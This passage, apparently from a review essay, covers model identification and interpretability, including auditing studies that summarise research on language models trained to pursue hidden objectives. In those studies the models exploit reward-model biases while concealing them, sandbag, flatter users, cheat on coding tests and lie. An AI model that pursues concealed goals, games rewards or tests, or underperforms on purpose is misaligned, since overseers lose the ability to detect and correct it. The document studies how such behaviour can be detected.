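In the tests so far, researchers chose from a list of existing models. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) searched for a model from scratch. Their target was a simulated zebrafish larva that swims and turns in response to moving stripes. Its brain has 36 units that a model must predict. Eight are in the early pretectum, which receives motion signals from the eyes, and 24 are in the late pretectum, which combines the signals from both eyes. The other four, the command units, control swimming and turning.

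Lueckmann and colleagues showed the fish four patterns of moving stripes: outward in both eyes, inward in both, outward in the left and inward in the right, and the reverse. They used three patterns to fit and test models and kept the fourth as an out-of-distribution check. A model had to predict 256 one-millisecond steps of activity, using its prediction for each step to make the next.

They began with the true circuit. When they withheld the signals from the eyes, it had a larger error than a naive baseline that assumed every unit's activity would stay the same. The rule for an early pretectum unit while the fish is not swimming explains why. The unit's activity h changes according to

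h(t) = 0.99 h(t − 1) + 0.01 d(t),

where d is the drive from the eyes. Suppose the stripes move steadily and keep both d and h at 0.5. If we set d to 0, the rule reduces h by 1 per cent at every step, and after 256 steps it predicts 0.5 × 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 0.04. The baseline predicts 0.5, which is correct.

The true rule describes how activity would fade if the visual input stopped, but the fish was still watching the stripes. A researcher who ranked models by their errors would have rejected the correct one because the data left out part of its input. When Lueckmann and colleagues put the visual signals back, the correct model's error fell to the level of rounding error.

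The same problem could affect benchmarks in which models predict recorded brain activity from past activity alone. Real animals also receive smells, sounds and other signals that the experimenter may not record. Lueckmann and colleagues suggest giving models the activity of sensory neurons as an input and having them predict only the activity of neurons further along.

### Searching with and without a wiring diagram

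Lueckmann and colleagues then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to write programs that predict the fish's activity. The search repeatedly picked a promising program, had the model revise it, and scored the result on the three familiar patterns, with a limit of 500 programs. One search was unconstrained, while the other received a description of the circuit's wiring.

The connection error measures how much a program's effective connections differ from the true circuit's. An effective connection is how much one unit's next activity would change if another unit's current activity changed slightly. The program and the circuit each have a 36 by 36 table of these connections, and the error is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two tables. Each unit's activity ranges from 0 to 1.

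| | Error on familiar patterns | Error on new pattern | Connection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, top-scoring program | 0.00005 | 0.13995 | 8.33 |
| With wiring, top-scoring program | 0.00001 | 0.00027 | 0.26 |
| Unconstrained, median of top 50 | 0.00009 | 0.00833 | 7.58 |
| With wiring, median of top 50 | 0.00004 | 0.00030 | 0.34 |

The top unconstrained program was almost perfect on familiar patterns, but its error was about 2,800 times as large on the new one. In the true circuit, late pretectum units respond to the early pretectum and do not influence one another. The program mostly missed the connections from the early pretectum and predicted late pretectum activity from earlier activity in the same area. This can work on familiar patterns because late pretectum activity also reflects what the eyes are seeing, but a new pattern can break that relationship.

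The top unconstrained program had the best score in the search, but its error on the new pattern was about 17 times the median for the 50 best unconstrained programs. Knowing the wiring reduced error on the new pattern by a factor of about 500 if we compare the two top programs, but by a factor of about 28 if we compare medians. The connection error was more consistent, since it was more than 20 times as large without the wiring on either comparison.

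Part of the difference in connections may come from how Lueckmann and colleagues measured them. They switched off the visual input and gave all 36 units the same activity, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The fish may never enter such states, and nothing makes an unconstrained program behave correctly in states absent from its training data. But the unconstrained program also failed a second test, which tracked the activity as it died away after a disturbance. It produced false oscillations, while the program with the wiring closely followed the true circuit.

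The wiring description included which early pretectum units connect to which late ones, but not how strongly, or whether a connection excites or inhibits. The second search worked out the signs and relative strengths from the activity, which is a real success because the wiring alone does not contain them. It is less impressive that the search found no false connections within the late pretectum, since the description included the fact that those units do not depend on their own past activity. The description also included which visual signal drives each early unit and the fact that swimming changes how these units update. A wiring diagram of a real brain might not supply all of this, and real recordings would contain noise and miss some neurons.

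### Inferring hidden similarity from a language model's answers

The zebrafish models were fitted to internal activity. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) instead tried to infer the representational geometry of language models from the models' answers alone, then checked the result against the models' hidden states. They tested eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 common English nouns and more than 17.5 million trials.

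Schiekiera and colleagues used two tasks from psychology. In the forced-choice task, a model received a cue word and 16 candidates and had to pick the two most closely related to the cue. Each cue had 313 trials, across which each of the other nouns in the vocabulary appeared once as a candidate. In the free-association task, the model received only the cue and produced five associated words, 126 times per cue. The two tasks therefore gave almost the same number of answers per cue, 626 and 630.

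For each task, they made a matrix with a row for each cue and a column for each possible answer. They counted two cues as similar if the model gave similar answers to both, giving less weight to answers that were common for all cues. They then correlated these similarities with those between the words' hidden states. The table shows the average over models, layers and four ways of extracting the hidden states. FastText is a set of word vectors learned from text, and BERT is an older language model.

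| Source of the word similarities | Correlation with hidden-state similarities |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

Forced choice revealed more because the model had to compare each cue with every other word in the vocabulary. The 626 picks for each cue also came from the same 5,000 words, so the rows for two cues usually had some answers in common. In free association, the model could answer with any word but often repeated itself, giving an average of only about 22 different answers per cue across all 126 runs. If "river" has no answers in common with either "kettle" or "tax", both pairs get a similarity of 0, and the answers cannot show which pair is closer in the hidden states.

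A correlation of 0.43 means the forced choices account for about 18 per cent of the variance in hidden similarity, compared with 3 per cent for free association. The other models' hidden states predicted this similarity much better than either. These language models therefore share much of their geometry, and a researcher could predict it fairly well without querying the target model.

To find out what the answers added, Schiekiera and colleagues predicted hidden similarities for words left out of the fitting. FastText, BERT and the hidden states of the other models explained 56.9 per cent of the variance on average. Adding the target model's answers from both tasks raised this to 58.7 per cent, and almost all the improvement came from forced choice. The answers contain information about the target model's hidden states, but on average they add little to predictions based on the other models.

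It was far easier to tell from the answers which model had produced them. Using the forced-choice similarities of a single word, a classifier identified the right model out of eight 99.96 per cent of the time, compared with 58.7 per cent for free association. But a model's answers could be recognisable for reasons other than a distinctive geometry, such as a tendency to pick common words.

The correlation also depends on which hidden states are used. For forced choice, it averaged 0.35 when the hidden states came from 50 ordinary sentences containing the word, and 0.46 when they came from the instructions for either task. The best-matching layer was about 30 per cent of the way through the network with the task instructions or a question about the word's meaning, but about 72 per cent of the way through with the ordinary sentences. A behavioural test therefore cannot recover a single geometry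 for the model, because the same word has different hidden states in different contexts and layers.

### Choosing stimuli, scores and assumptions

Collecting more responses helps only if they distinguish between the possible structures. In the zebrafish, the faulty program would probably still have looked almost perfect after more recordings of the three familiar patterns, but a single new pattern revealed the fault. The two language tasks produced the same number of answers, but one gave much more information about hidden states than the other. When researchers have particular models to compare, they can choose stimuli for which the models predict different responses. In simulations in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), such stimuli identified the right model more often than random ones did.

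A score is also hard to interpret without a comparison. To interpret AlexNet's score against the brain, we need to know its score against another AlexNet, and the forced-choice correlation of 0.43 is easier to judge alongside the 0.74 from other models. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) found that models with nearly equal accuracy can capture different parts of a brain's responses, a difference that a single score can hide.

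The most successful methods all relied on knowledge that did not come from the responses. CKA could find the right architecture because Han and colleagues had included it among the candidates, and the second zebrafish search started with the wiring. Jonas and Kording could see the errors in the microprocessor study only because they knew how the chip worked. Such knowledge has to be correct, since a wrong wiring diagram would rule out the true circuit.

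Before running an experiment, researchers can simulate it, as Avitan and Golan did, treating each candidate model in turn as the true one and using the planned stimuli and score with realistic noise. If the analysis often picks the wrong model, the real experiment cannot distinguish between the candidates. Even if the analysis usually picks the right one, the experiment may still mislead, because the brain might not work like any of them.

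## What evidence from inside the system adds

Researchers with access to a system's hidden states can read them while the system works, or change them and observe the effect on the output. Anderson accepted that physiology might rule out some of his theories that mimic one another, and the search for the zebrafish circuit did much better with a wiring diagram. But conclusions from internal evidence also depend on the stimuli and the analysis, and several explanations may still fit.

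### Reading and intervening

Recording both hidden units distinguishes the mixing network from the plain one, which no test of outputs can do. The recording shows that the mixing network holds the difference between its inputs, but not whether the network uses it. To find out, a researcher has to change the second unit's value and check whether the output changes.

A failure to decode something from a system's internal states is also hard to interpret. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tried to use a language model's hidden states to identify a path that the model could have chosen but didn't. In an early version of the test, a decoder could find the answer by detecting the chosen path and eliminating it. In a version without this flaw, the decoder was right 52.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Sion concludes only that this decoder found nothing, because another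 method might still find a representation of the path.

Reading a network's internal states can also suggest structure when the network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "active" brain regions because it did not correct for the number of tests. The paper describes a similar result in which a probe trained on the hidden states of the language model BERT could partly separate positive from negative film reviews, even though the model's weights were random. Even a random network passes on some information about its input, so researchers should compare a probe's score on a trained network with that on a randomised copy.

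The researcher also has to choose what to put in place of the original state. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked the small language model Qwen3-0.6B for the capitals of countries. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they had for other capital questions, the preference hardly changed, because their activity was nearly the same for every question. The model needed this constant signal, but there was no evidence that the neurons stored anything about a particular capital.

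### The hidden-objective experiment

Samuel Marks and colleagues tested how much access to a model's weights and training data helps investigators in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in its reward model, the program that scores answers during training. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four other teams then tried to discover the objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed.

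The fourth team lacked both the internal states and the training data, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to samples of the training data. Also, only one team had restricted access, and people can't play the game again once they know the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which tested whether auditors could spot models that deliberately underperform, acknowledges the same limit on what a single team's result can show.

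AI agents can replay the game as often as researchers like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, training-data search and interpretability tools found the hidden objective 13 per cent of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to finding the objective. This is better evidence that internal access helps, although Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agents.

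### Later comparisons of access

In later experiments, the benefit of internal access was smaller and less consistent. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool added to chat used a second model to write many passages for the model under investigation to continue. It raised success to 58 per cent without access to hidden states.

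Tools that read or changed hidden states raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit. On models that had received stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered average success by 3 to 4 percentage points. Sometimes a tool found useful evidence but the investigator missed its meaning. For example, one model cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected answers. A tool detected features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code. The success rates therefore depend on the investigator's skill as well as the information in the hidden states.

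The test models may also disclose their biases too readily. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between the success of prompt-only audits and how often the models stated their planted bias. We expect internal access to matter more for a model that never mentions its bias.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pando* by controlling what models revealed. They trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten facts. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to explain it falsely, and a third had no training in explanation. An AI analyst saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

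When the explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, the best internal tools improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These tools used gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each input would change the decision. Other tools gave no reliable benefit, apparently because they mostly detected which facts were in the prompt, whether or not the decision depended on them.

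Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found a similar weakness in three tools that read hidden states. An AI predictor had to judge whether a particular change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. It did no better with the tools than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated whether one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues recommend checking causal claims by changing the prompt or the hidden states. Their test covers mostly simple behaviours, and they note that the tools might do better on more sophisticated ones.

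In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied access and the amount of data separately. In one task, they trained small networks to detect lies by four language models. Each detector's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so guessing gives 0.5.

| What the detector receives | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
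|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, detectors trained on 100 transcripts with one hidden layer scored slightly higher than those trained on 3,000 without any. But even with every available layer and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie absent from the detector's training. In the training transcripts, the models were following a hidden instruction to lie. The detector wasn't given that instruction, but the hidden states may have contained traces of it, so a high score could partly reflect detection of the instruction instead of the lie.

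The value of access to a system's internals also depends on the question. The gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people is a property of its outputs. To measure it, Goyal and colleagues needed enough queries and a large enough analysis network, and access to hidden layers helped little. In another task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the classifier's output for a different input. With predictions alone, the score was about 0.5 however much data the auditor had, and access to hidden layers improved it substantially.

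### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even complete access to a system's internals may not lead to a single explanation. Suppose a network computes XOR using two pairs of hidden units. The first pair stores "x₁ or x₂" and "x₁ and x₂", and the readout subtracts the second value from the first. The other pair stores "x₁ but not x₂" and "x₂ but not x₁", and the readout adds them. The network adds the two results and answers 1 if the total is above 0.5. Either pair alone gives the right answers, so two researchers who delete different pairs will find different circuits that both compute XOR perfectly.

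A stricter test transfers states between inputs. For the input (1, 0), we can replace the "or" unit's value of 1 with 0, its value for (0, 0). The output stays at 1 because the second pair still adds 1 to the total. It would change to 0 if the first pair were the whole mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of redundancy overdetermination, and recommends a wider range of interventions to reveal it.

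Méloux and colleagues found the 85 perfect circuits in their XOR experiment by deletion alone, but they also used the stricter test. They took two algorithms that build XOR from simpler logic gates and searched for groups of neurons whose states could represent the intermediate steps. They counted a match as perfect if every transfer of states had the effect expected under the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

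When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations they found rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had only one interpretation of its circuits, and fewer than 2 per cent had only one perfect match for an algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations but left many.

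These totals include cases where the same algorithm fits different groups of neurons, which is a milder disagreement than finding two different algorithms. Choosing the simplest explanation also failed to narrow the candidates to one.

### Circuits in language models

Researchers have since looked for the same problem in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that if two largely separate sets of connections make nearly the same contribution to a model's output, either set can serve as an accurate circuit. The proof assumes that such sets exist, so only measurements can show how common they are.

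Yavuz measured something similar in three small models, using questions with an intermediate step. To name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model has to work out that the country is France. When Yavuz set 12 neurons to the activity they had while the model answered the intermediate question, Qwen3-1.7B said "France" instead of "Paris". This intervention made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons and found that in 17 of those 28 cases, two groups with no neuron in common could each produce the switch to the intermediate answer. Giving the neurons activity from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption.

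Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, conclude that a difference in connections between extracted circuits does not imply a difference in mechanism, because the extraction method picks from many interchangeable circuits. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models on the task of continuing a repeated sequence, using common tokens for some circuits and rare ones for others. The circuits had different connections but worked about equally well on each other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared across most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. As a check, Makou and colleagues applied the same tests to small networks that used different parts for two rules, and the tests detected the difference.

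Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a less reassuring result with GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the recipient's name. Mahale varied seven settings that researchers choose when searching for circuits, and 7,561 combinations produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour happens and how many parts it involves. Pairs of combinations led to different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common in the late layers. The circuits' functions were also almost uncorrelated.

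Makou and colleagues used one search method, whereas Mahale also varied the standard by which a circuit counts as successful. More than half of Mahale's circuits were judged by how much removing them harmed the answer. A circuit that meets this standard might not produce the answer by itself, so we wouldn't expect all of Mahale's circuits to be interchangeable. Differing standards can't fully explain the disagreement, since 59 per cent of pairs still disagreed when both circuits had met the same standard. Each experiment covers only one or two tasks, and Mahale's covers a single small model.

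What circuits reveal also depends on the size of their components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components recur across examples of a task, but unrelated tasks use mostly the same components. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples.

### What the chosen texts and features hide

Researchers often interpret a unit in a neural network by finding the sentences that activate it most and looking for a common theme. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that a unit in BERT could seem to encode one concept when the sentences came from one text collection and a different concept when they came from another.

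Suppose a unit responds to both sport and dates. Even with a perfect recording of its activity, researchers can mistake what it responds to, depending on the text they use. In a collection of match reports, every sentence is about sport, so the sentences that activate the unit most are those with dates, and it looks like a date unit. In a history book where almost every sentence contains a date, it looks like a sport unit.

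Circuits can depend on the chosen texts as well. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits found with different variants of the same task. Only 43 of 136 pairs had circuits that each explained the model's behaviour on the other variant too. Makou and colleagues' circuits may have transferred better because the researchers changed only how common the tokens were.

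Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that simple features can dominate a network's hidden representations even when the network computes complex features equally well. Suppose one hidden unit stores a simple feature as 3 or −3 and another stores a complex feature as 1 or −1. If the features are independent and both values of each are equally common, their variances are 9 and 1, so the simple feature accounts for 90 per cent of the total variance. The network can still output both features equally well, because the readout can multiply the second unit by 3.

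Suppose a network's output depends on a simple feature and a complex one, but the distances between its hidden states mostly reflect the simple one. A researcher who compared those distances might overlook the complex feature. Two networks could look alike because they share the simple feature, even if they compute different complex ones. Changing each unit in turn would show that the output depends on both features.

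### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues note that a pragmatist can accept several explanations if each helps people predict and control the system. Physicists already do something similar with Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe motion using different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Others want a unique explanation so that they can understand what the system actually does. They need stricter tests, and Méloux and colleagues concede that a unique explanation may be impossible to find without further constraints.

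The pragmatic position is reasonable, but we need to know which predictions an explanation has to get right. In the XOR network with two pairs of units, an explanation based on either pair predicts every output correctly. But it also wrongly implies that deleting that pair would make the network fail. An engineer who wanted to switch off the behaviour would need to know about both pairs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends that researchers state in advance which questions an explanation should answer, including questions about interventions, and measure its errors on them.

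Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to state their assumptions as well. None of the ten interpretability papers they examined had a section on the assumptions that would justify its causal conclusions. Such assumptions can narrow the possible explanations to one. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that a method can identify a system's hidden factors, apart from trivial differences, if certain conditions hold. The theorems about recovering a network's weights also depend on such conditions.

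The case for a unique explanation is strongest when people have to act on it together. Mahale notes that European Union law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document their systems' general logic. The document is of little use if another competent analyst, using the same tools, would have reported the opposite. But the analysts only have to agree on the claims in the document. They could name different connections, as in Makou and colleagues' circuits, and still agree about how the model copies a sequence. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related test of whether two models share an interpretation, which doesn't require finding the interpretation first.

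An auditor looking for a hidden objective can likewise accept two explanations that place the objective in different neurons. But if one explanation includes the objective and the other leaves it out, the auditor has to find an intervention where their predictions differ, even if both have passed every test so far.
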